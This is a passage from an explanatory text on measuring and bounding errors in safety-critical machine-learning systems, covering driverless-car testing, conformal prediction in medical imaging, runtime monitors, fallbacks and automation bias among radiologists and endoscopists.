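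One remedy is to train on edited images. *RoentMod* (2025) artificially added single diseases to X-rays so that a program could learn each disease separately from those that usually occur with it. This largely removed the shortcuts the researchers tested for, but models trained on many more patients did better on outside data. Another remedy is to adjust the measurements from different scanners to look alike. Pritha and colleagues tried this, but their programs could still recognise the scanner.

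Hospitals can't rely on heat maps to catch the remaining errors. These maps, also called saliency maps, colour the parts of an image that most influenced the program. DeGrave and colleagues used them to find suspicious features across many images. But when Chapagai and colleagues used them to predict which individual answers were wrong, the maps barely improved on predictions based on the program's confidence alone.

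### From a test score to a range

Suppose a program detects 95 of 100 diseased patients. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but another 100 diseased patients would probably give a slightly different number. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Zech and colleagues used for their percentages, gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.7% to 98.4%. These limits are chosen so that a program with a true sensitivity of 88.7% would detect 95 or more of 100 diseased patients only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 98.4% would detect 95 or fewer just as rarely.

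Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the program might therefore miss from 16 to 113. If it detected the disease in 950 of 1,000 such patients, the interval for its sensitivity would narrow to about 93.5% to 96.3%. The interval is wider for small subgroups. If ten of the patients were under 40 and the program detected the disease in nine of them, its sensitivity for that group could be from 56% to nearly 100%.

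These intervals assume that the patients are independent and resemble those the program will be used on. Two images of the same tumour are not two independent cases. An interval accounts only for chance variation, so the lung-fluid results at Stanford could fall far outside a narrow interval calculated at the NIH.

### When no failure has happened yet

The same reasoning gives a limit when a test produces no failures at all. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

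(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 braking tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. It may be far lower, but the tests can't show that.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this argument to driverless cars, using the formula from reliability engineering. Against a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the US figure of 1.19 for 2024, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. The requirement grows as the human death rate falls. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the US rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, which raises the requirement to about 273 million miles.

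The test can continue after one death, but it then requires more miles. The upper limit on the death rate is about 4.7/n after one death, compared with 3/n after none, so at the 2025 rate the fleet would need about 430 million miles.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock used 2013 US rates to calculate the miles needed for three claims at 95% confidence.

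| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

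The last row assumes that the car is 20% better and that the developer wants an 80% chance of showing it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Today's fleets are larger, but they cover most of their distance after release, when the public is already exposed to the risk. Developers can get answers much sooner from injuries and crashes, but a car with fewer minor crashes will not necessarily have fewer fatal ones.

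In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that this calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Every developer of a driverless car takes precautions, and evidence from those precautions should count. Suppose that earlier tests leave a developer 90% sure that the car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 10% chance that the true rate is 5. After 50 million miles without a death, the developer can be about 99% sure of the lower rate. But a developer who started at 50% would reach only 90%. The objection is correct, but it makes the answer depend heavily on how confident the developer was beforehand, so an assessor has to check the basis for that confidence.

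### Scenario tests

Waiting for crashes takes too long, so testers create dangerous situations. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare their scenario test to a driving licence exam. They took 11,701 examples of vehicles cutting in from recorded traffic and worked out how hard the car behind would have to brake. They left out cases that needed no reaction and cases where a collision was unavoidable, and ran more tests where the danger was greater.

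In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a behavioral safety assessment on Autoware, an open-source driving program, in a simulated town in daytime and fair weather. Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios, where passing meant avoiding a collision in every case. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases on a marked crossing, but hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases away from one.

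The failures are more informative than the passes. Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% on a similar mix of cases. The team also tested a Tesla running an older version of Full Self-Driving in ten cases on a test track. It passed all ten, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Testers can draw stronger conclusions if they assume that a car that passes one case will also pass slightly different ones, but a network can respond very differently to small changes.

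### Making rare dangers frequent

A scenario test can't give a crash rate, because the tester chose how often each danger would appear. Importance sampling solves this. The tester makes dangerous events common in simulation and then gives each crash a weight that reflects how rare the event is in normal traffic:

weight = probability in normal traffic / probability in the test

Suppose another driver runs a red light once in every 100,000 times that a car crosses a junction. The tester makes it happen once in ten crossings, so each of these events has a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 simulated crossings, about 1,000 drivers run the light and the car hits 200 of them. The estimated crash rate is then

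200 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 2 per million crossings

Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million crossings to produce the same 200 crashes.

The method depends on simulating the right dangers often enough. If the tester never simulates a driver reversing out of a side street, crashes of that kind will be missing from the estimate. If the tester simulates it too rarely, one crash with a very large weight can dominate the result.

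In real traffic the tester also has to decide which vehicle should misbehave, and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a network to make those decisions. Nearly all driving is uneventful, so they trained it only on moments when a crash was possible. They then tested a simulated car on 400-metre drives along a two-lane motorway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in ordinary simulation and an average of 91,000 with the trained network, about 2,100 times fewer. The weighted estimate from the network agreed with the ordinary one. The comparison excludes the computing needed for training.

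The newer Michigan work applies importance sampling to a whole route with junctions and roundabouts. At critical moments, the simulator selects the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous moves more frequent. After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, around 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed faults that no scenario had targeted. For example, the car got stuck in one roundabout after steering around a vehicle that had edged into its path, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position.

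Commercial systems have fewer faults, so it was unclear whether such methods would find any. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, in a commercial self-driving truck system, two methods found rare failures that ordinary random simulation had missed. The researchers traced groups of these failures to specific flaws in the truck's perception. This is good evidence that the methods can find faults in a mature system, but estimating how often a fault will cause a crash is harder.

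### What simulation leaves out

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it matches the crash rate in the simulated traffic. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of red-light crashes will be half the true rate, however many times the tester runs the simulation.

Simulated sensors are one source of error, because a simulator that leaves out low sun or dirt on the lens will not produce the mistakes they cause. The Michigan team avoided simulating sensors by giving Autoware the true position of every object, so it measured how often Autoware's planner crashes when perception is perfect. Such a test could not have revealed how Uber's software would respond to Elaine Herzberg, because it would have given the software her correct class every time. Testers can add perception errors instead, but the result then depends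 on how realistic those errors are.

Simulated people are harder to check. Liu and colleagues made simulated drivers sometimes overlook nearby vehicles, and set the frequency of each kind of mistake to match real crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had tuned the simulator to crash data. The records also describe people driving among other people, who may behave differently around a driverless car, for example by cutting in because they expect it to yield.

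*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulated crashes are unrealistic in how people behave, how vehicles move and how often each type occurs. Its simulator, CrashSim, finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. This could make individual crashes more believable, but crash records contain little about crashes that people avoided. A tester still needs to repeat a sample of the simulated cases on a track, with the real sensors running, and compare the results.

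### New software and old evidence

All these results apply to the version tested. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after the Michigan team reported it, so the measured crash rate is for the old version. The new version is probably better, but a repair can introduce another fault, and Kalra and Paddock point out that confirming an improvement statistically can take many millions of miles.

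Some changes to a driving system invalidate more of the earlier test evidence than others. If engineers alter one rule in a separate planning module, they can concentrate their tests on the situations where that rule applies. Retraining an end-to-end network may change its behaviour anywhere, including on roads where the previous version drove perfectly. A new camera or a new city can also weaken the evidence, even if the software stays the same.

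The best inexpensive check is to replay recorded situations through both versions and examine every case where they choose different actions. If a tester replays 30,000 independent situations and finds no difference, the 3/n rule implies that the versions probably differ in fewer than one situation in 10,000. But Americans have only about one road death for every 90 million miles they drive, so the remaining differences could still include the situations in which people die. The mailing-list contributor's group has studied how to carry over part of the evidence after a change, but the contributor says strong claims remain hard to prove.

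A new version of an imaging program may rank patients better and still miss more disease if its scores are lower and the hospital keeps the old threshold. The hospital should therefore run each new version on its own labelled cases and choose the threshold again before using it on patients.

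## Bounding errors while the system runs

Tests before release can't cover every road or patient, so developers add safeguards that work while the system runs. Some limit how often outputs may be wrong. Others, called runtime monitors, are separate checks that can trigger a safer fallback, such as stopping the car or passing a scan to a radiologist. All these safeguards depend on assumptions, and a change in weather or equipment that causes errors in the system can also make those assumptions false.

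### Conformal prediction

A detector may report "pedestrian, 90%" and be right much less than nine times in ten. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. It works with any model and needs no retraining. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard procedure. With 999 calibration cases and a 5% error rate, it has four steps:

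1. Collect 999 labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a high score means a bad mistake.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.95, which is the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.88.
4. For each new case, keep every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.88, or 12%.

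If the model gives a new object 55% for pedestrian, 30% for cyclist and 10% for bin, the set is "pedestrian or cyclist", and the planner can leave room for both.

The guarantee comes from ranking all the scores. If the new case resembles the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This holds however accurate the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets. A set that contains every possible answer is always right but useless to a planner. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, only such a set can guarantee an error rate of 5% or less.

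The 95% is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. Another 999 calibration cases would give a slightly different threshold, and by Angelopoulos and Bates's formula the true rate for any one threshold will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.4%. Averaging over new cases can also hide errors in a subgroup. If 5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and the set is wrong for all of them, the system can still meet its 95% target by being right about everyone else. The developer can calibrate separately for each group, but this requires enough labelled cases from each. No method can guarantee 95% for every individual case without further assumptions.

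The requirement that new cases resemble the calibration cases is called exchangeability. It means that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. The requirement is violated if, for example, it snows in a city where all the calibration images were taken in dry conditions.

### Limiting the lesion area missed

When a program outlines a tumour, the doctor needs to know how much of the tumour the outline leaves out. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to losses of this kind. The loss must have a maximum, B, and must never rise as the program becomes more cautious. The share of tumour pixels missed meets both conditions, because lowering the program's threshold can only add pixels to the outline. The developer chooses the least cautious threshold for which

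(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 99 calibration patients, a target of 10% and a maximum loss (B) of 1, the program may miss at most 9.1% of the tumour on average in those patients. This limit is below 10% because B allows for the program missing the next patient's tumour completely.

The guarantee covers the average loss, so a program could meet the 10% target by outlining nine tumours perfectly and missing the tenth. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, report a similar pattern in image outlining, with very high miss rates on some images and negligible ones on others. The guarantee also does not limit false positives, so a program could meet the target by marking the whole image.

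The number of false positives needed to meet the risk limit varies widely. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a program that detects small growths in the lungs. For growths that at least three radiologists had marked, the program reached a sensitivity of 91.35%, higher than individual radiologists generally achieve, with 2.25 false positives per scan. For the growths that radiologists disagreed about most, it needed 118 false positives per scan. A better model can reduce the number. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) built the risk limit into the training of a program that outlines growths in the gut, which cut its false-positive rate by 23% to 42%.

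A system can also meet an overall error limit while missing many of the errors that are hardest to find. Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, built a program that warns a reviewer where an outline is probably wrong. With a single threshold, it met its target of missing at most 20% of errors overall, but missed 31.8% of the errors far from the outline in skin images and 36.4% in breast ultrasound. A reviewer who follows the outline will not come across those errors. With separate thresholds for the areas near to and far from the outline, these figures fell to 19.3% and 20.9%, though the warnings covered slightly more of each image.

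Changing the threshold can't prevent every miss. Paul and colleagues cite work on tumour scans in which the method could limit the share of tumour volume missed but not the chance of missing a whole lesion. If the network gives a lesion's pixels no higher probability than healthy tissue, lowering the threshold doesn't recover the lesion.

### Moving the guarantee to another hospital

In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) tested what happens when the patients change. They set thresholds for outlining 12 organs on one collection of CT scans, aiming to miss no more than 10% of each organ, then applied them to a second collection of cancer and surgical patients. Seven organs exceeded the limit. For the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, the share missed rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Two of the five organs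 that passed did so only because their threshold was zero, which marks everything.

Labelling new scans from the second collection made the 10% error limit hold again for six organs. Keeping the average error within the limit took 10 to 15 scans, but for the worst organ, 17.4% of individual scans still exceeded the limit. A stricter method, which limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold, needed 25 scans and left at most 1% of individual scans over the limit. The extra scans look worth labelling if the outlines will guide radiotherapy.

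In *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026), a program for outlining blood vessels in the eye was guaranteed to miss at most 15% of vessel pixels. At a new site it missed 27%, and nobody could have known without labelling some of the new images. Six labelled images were enough to restore the guarantee. Six is the smallest number for which the formula above can give a 15% limit, and the program must then miss less than 1% on average on those six images. A threshold that meets this requirement may mark many pixels that aren't vessels.

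### Guarantees on the road

For a car, nightfall can be the equivalent of a new site. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a detector's threshold on clear-day images so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Separate night-time thresholds brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No planner can brake for 117 false alarms, so this detector isn't good enough for night driving. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify its conditions, and the team's camera-based weather estimators did not reliably detect fog.

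Taylor and colleagues instead propose choosing how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. If that number is λ, the car keeps every detection with a calibrated probability of at least 1 / (1 + λ). This is the braking threshold calculated earlier, where a ratio of 99 gave 1%. The method makes the trade-off between misses and false alarms explicit, but the team has not yet added a guarantee on misses.

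Predictions of other vehicles' movements have the same weakness. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to enlarge each predicted region by the most that prediction errors are expected to grow between calibration and use, but that maximum must itself be assumed. Once some results from a new place are available, a statistical test can show that conditions there differ from those in calibration. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) ran such a test on driving planners in an unfamiliar region, where the average error was 18 metres larger. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

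Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, give a guarantee about the gap between the car and other road users. The planner picks a path and estimates the smallest gap over the next four seconds. The car then subtracts a correction, calibrated on how far such estimates exceeded the real gap in earlier drives. If the estimate is 2 metres and the correction 1.43 metres, the real gap should be at least 0.57 metres in 90% of drives. In the planner that Shah and colleagues tested, by contrast, the safety margin depends on how accurately the predictor estimates its own uncertainty.

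On 300 recorded drives, the guarantee held 93.3% to 96.7% of the time. Basing the estimate on the worst predicted futures cut the correction from 1.43 metres to 0.03 metres, because that estimate was already cautious. The share of drives in which the car could certify that it would not touch anything rose from 68.7% to 87.3%.

A 90% guarantee is far too weak for avoiding collisions, even though most failures would only mean a smaller gap than promised. Raising it to 99.999% would take at least 99,999 calibration drives. Using the guarantee can also undermine it, because if the car leaves larger gaps, other drivers may cut into them more often than they did in the calibration drives. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) deals with this by alternating between driving and recalibrating until the results settle.

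### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If a guarantee can fail without warning when conditions change, the system needs a way to detect the change. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each image differs from the training images. The developer can set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of familiar images trigger false alarms.

The developer can't put a similar limit on missed alarms, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. A detector that flags snow may miss a cracked lens. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a car, since a system that checks ten images a second would average one false alarm every ten seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row before responding reduces the number of false alarms acted on, but it also delays the response to real problems.

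A program may still give the right answer on an unfamiliar image. In the study of eye images, a classifier could tell the sites apart almost perfectly. A detector that sensitive would flag every image from a new camera, including those the program outlines well. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) found in simulation that its monitor sometimes triggered the fallback when the system would have stayed safe without it. The system also had no way to return to normal operation afterwards.

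Some monitors look for contradictions instead. If the lidar reports an object where the camera reports empty road, at least one of them is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) used diagnostic checks across a whole perception system to identify which part had failed. In simulated driving with Baidu's Apollo software, these checks did better than simpler monitors and needed little computing. Such checks can miss errors when two sensors agree but are both wrong. A camera-only car can't compare its cameras with lidar in fog. The US regulator has investigated whether Tesla's software responds properly to poor visibility.

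*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) judges a monitor on whether it makes the system safer without making it less available, because a monitor that stopped the car at every frame would never miss an error.

### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and would get 50 of them wrong.

| Scans answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
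|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| The 900 most confident | 27 | 3% |
| The 700 most confident | 7 | 1% |

Researchers call the share of cases a program answers its "coverage". (In conformal prediction, the same word means the share of prediction sets that contain the truth.) At 70% coverage the program is wrong a fifth as often, but someone else has to read the other 300 scans. Those scans are harder, since the program would have got 43 of them wrong. These figures don't show whether people would do better on them.

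Abstention works only if the program tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If confidence were unrelated to errors, answering 700 scans would leave about 35 mistakes, still an error rate of 5%. Any threshold low enough to keep the program useful also lets through some confident mistakes. The problem is worse for a car, because when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, there is no confidence score to check.

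The error rate also needs checking within groups. A program may decline to read most scans from one old X-ray machine, which sends those patients back to ordinary reading. It may also read those scans with high confidence and often be wrong, while its overall error rate stays at 1%.

### Sensors that fail together

Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's misses have a shared cause that affects both at once. The chance that both miss is then

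0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

Both sensors then miss together one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as without the shared cause. Because nearly all of these joint misses come from that cause, a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help. Halving the shared causes would halve the joint misses.

Besides heavy rain, a shared power supply or roof mount can cause sensors to fail together. Two networks can both miss a person lying on the ground if the people who labelled their training images overlooked such cases. Using sensors that work on different physical principles protects against only some of these causes.

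A tester can look for joint misses directly. At a rate of one in 10,000, about three should turn up among 30,000 pedestrians. To support a claim of one in a million, the tester needs about three million pedestrians without a joint miss, so developers who quote such a figure have usually multiplied two miss rates and assumed the misses are independent.

The error rates also depend on how the car combines the two sensors' reports. If it brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it gets the low joint miss rate but also brakes for every phantom pedestrian that either one reports. If it brakes only when both agree, it brakes for fewer phantoms but misses nearly two real pedestrians in 1,000, more than it would miss with either sensor alone.

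### Judging whether a failure matters

A self-driving car that stopped for every perception failure would make little progress, so a monitor needs to identify the failures that endanger the car's current plan. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng et al., 2024) presents SPARQ, a neural network that estimates whether a failure does so. It takes in the scene as the car perceives it, the planned path, and the estimated position and speed of a missed object, then rates the plan as safe, risky or critical. If the plan is unsafe, SPARQ rates alternatives and proposes a better one. It can rate about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds.

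To train it, the team removed a vehicle from recorded Las Vegas traffic and let a planner choose paths with that vehicle absent. They then put the vehicle back and scored each path against ranked rules, the first of which was to avoid a collision. This gave about 1.5 million altered scenes.

The researchers compared SPARQ with methods that assume the worst about the missed vehicle. One marks everywhere the vehicle could go and rejects any plan that enters that area. Another assumes both vehicles steer towards a collision. The table converts the published precision and recall for critical plans into counts per 100 such plans.

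| Method | Critical plans caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92 | 36 |
| Everywhere the vehicle could go at constant speed | 92 | 171 |
| Everywhere it could go if its speed may change | 99 | 231 |
| Both vehicles steer towards a collision | 94 | 315 |

SPARQ raises far fewer false alarms than the most cautious method, but it passes eight in 100 critical plans, compared with one in 100 for that method. In the two recoveries the paper illustrates, SPARQ found a way round the missed vehicle, once by changing lanes and once by leaving the road. The worst-case method would have accepted only a complete stop.

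The comparison favours SPARQ somewhat, because the same scoring rules produced both its training labels and the correct answers in the test. A larger limitation is that SPARQ needs another monitor to detect that an object is missing and estimate where it is. The experiments supplied this information, so they don't show how SPARQ performs when the first monitor is wrong or raises no alert.

### A simple controller that can take over

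Proving things about a large neural network is very hard, much harder than proving that a short braking program will stop a car. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design known as Simplex that uses this difference. The complex controller drives, and a simple verified one takes over just before the car reaches a state in which the simple one could no longer keep it safe.

With the braking force and delays in the EU's cut-in rule, a car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 20 metres to stop. If the override checks the distance ten times a second, the car gets 1.4 metres closer between checks, so the override has to brake once an obstacle is within about 21 metres. Until then, the complex controller can make any mistake without causing the car to hit a stationary obstacle.

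The proof assumes that the brakes work as specified and that the measured distance is right. On a wet road with half the braking force, the override would have to act at about 37 metres. If perception may place obstacles up to 2 metres too far away, the override has to act 2 metres sooner. If perception misses the obstacle, the override never acts, so it should have its own sensor. The override also has to be switched on, and Volvo's emergency braking was off in the Tempe crash.

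### Proving safety from an assumed error limit

Such a proof is difficult to extend to a camera because nobody can define mathematically which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian. Engineers instead assume a limit on the vision system's error and prove that the car is safe as long as the error stays within it.

For example, suppose a car measures its distance from the centre of the lane and removes a tenth of the measured offset at each step:

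next offset = 0.9 × current offset − 0.1 × measurement error

If the error never exceeds half a metre and the car starts within half a metre of the centre, the next offset is at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 metres. The same argument applies at every later step, so a car with 0.8 metres to spare on each side stays in its lane. The proof covers every possible sequence of errors within the limit, which no number of simulations can do.

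The error limit is the analysis's weak point because it comes from tests. After 3,000 independent images without an error above half a metre, the true rate of such errors could still be one in 1,000 images, or one every 100 seconds at ten images a second. A single error of 3 metres would move this car from 0.5 to 0.75 metres off centre, still inside the lane. A second one immediately afterwards would move it to 0.98 metres, over the line. The analysis therefore needs to limit the number of consecutive bad images as well as the size of each error.

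In 2023 Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues used probabilities instead of a fixed limit to analyse a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network gave each wrong answer on test images, then calculated the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. This estimate will be too optimistic if the test images are easier than real ones, or if one bad image makes the next more likely to be bad and the table leaves this out.

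### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good fallback for a wind turbine, because stationary blades are much less dangerous to an eagle. It is less reliable for a car. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station creates a new danger. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out and blocked other traffic. Cruise's taxi had the opposite problem, because it pulled over as its fallback when it should have stayed still.

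A fallback can also leave the vehicle stuck even if it avoids every collision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in simulation that monitors that checked only for immediate physical danger missed faulty commands that made the route impossible to complete. Checking further ahead helped, but the vehicle also needed a workable alternative when the monitor rejected a command.

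In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system with a library of recovery manoeuvres recovered better when a vision-language model chose among them. The library alone was not enough. The strongest models still sometimes misjudged movement, but they revised their choice when a rule-based checker rejected it. Choosing and revising take time, so the method suits a car that is blocked at low speed better than one about to hit something.

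Medical systems have more time but can still run out of staff. If a software fault makes a screening program fall back on radiologists for every scan on the same morning, a backlog will form and some women will wait longer for a diagnosis.

Developers need to test each fallback together with the fault that triggers it. A car that pulls over correctly on a test track with working cameras may fail to find the kerb when it has to pull over because its cameras are muddy.

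## Using people as a safeguard

Many fallbacks pass the problem to a person, such as a radiologist who reads the scans a program declines or a driver who takes back control of the car. The person has to notice the machine's mistakes in time to act, and working beside a machine can make that harder.

### Four places for a person

| Role | Example | Time to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | A radiologist reads each mammogram with the program's marks on it | Seconds to minutes | The person may accept an output without checking it |
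| Watching and taking over | A driver supervises a Level 2 car | Often a few seconds at most | Attention drifts when nothing goes wrong |
| Answering questions remotely | An assistant tells a driverless taxi whether a road is closed | Usually seconds | The car has to realise that it needs help |
| Reviewing afterwards | A hospital rereads scans that the program cleared | Days to years | The harm may already have happened |

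Reviewing a program's decisions afterwards can protect later patients, but random checks find few errors when errors are rare. If a program wrongly clears ten women in 10,000, a radiologist who rereads 500 randomly chosen cleared scans will come across an average of 0.5 missed cancers. It is more efficient to look back at the scans of women who were later found to have cancer.

### When the person and the machine miss the same cases

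Suppose an AI program misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and so does a radiologist. If their errors are independent, the radiologist misses a tenth of the cancers that the program misses:

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If the radiologist instead misses half of the cancers that the program misses, the result is five times as high:

0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

The radiologist can still miss 10% of the cancers overall by missing five of the ten cancers the program missed and five of the 90 it found. As with a camera and a lidar, you can't calculate the joint miss rate from the two separate rates alone.

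Even the 5% assumes that a woman goes for further tests if either the radiologist or the program finds the cancer. If the radiologist has the final say and dismisses four of the program's 90 correct alarms, nine cancers in 100 go undetected, almost as many as when the radiologist works alone.

The radiologist and the program make some of the same errors, partly because some tumours are faint. The program's output can also change how the radiologist looks at the image, and a hospital has more control over this second cause.

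### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested it on 27 radiologists. Each radiologist assigned 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a breast image is, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

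| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

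The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. Some BI-RADS errors also make no difference to the patient, since categories 1 and 2 both mean she needs no further tests.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment in which ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program. On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the program. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely when using it. At these rates, if a program missed 10% of cancers, the program and the reader would both miss about 2.9% of all cancers when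 the reader worked alone, and 6.1% when the reader could see the program's output.

However, the AI-assisted round always came second, and readers also became better at clearing healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged (39%, up from 21%). A general reluctance to recall women in the second round could explain part of both changes. The program missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, but the researchers had chosen the test cases to include many errors.

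The effect of experience differs between studies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers who checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the program raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the program. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without the program. Each group had only 30 readings in each condition, so this is weak evidence that very experienced readers are unaffected by false alarms.

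People can also reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. A hospital that warns its staff only about automation bias could make them more prone to this aversion.

### When people and AI do better together

The evidence for AI assistance is strongest in tasks where a program flags something that a doctor can check. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in a randomised trial with 685 patients, AI assistance raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the MASAI trial, radiologists also had higher sensitivity when they worked with AI.

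A German randomised trial found no significant gain from AI assistance for experienced doctors, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that AI assistance also increases the removal of harmless polyps by roughly 11% to 39%.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a system that is better than they are. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

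In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI in many fields. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, perhaps because they could tell when to overrule it. If so, people may become less useful as a check on individual outputs as the AI improves, even though its remaining errors still matter.

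### Whether doctors lose skill

A doctor who relies on a program may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In colonoscopies without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

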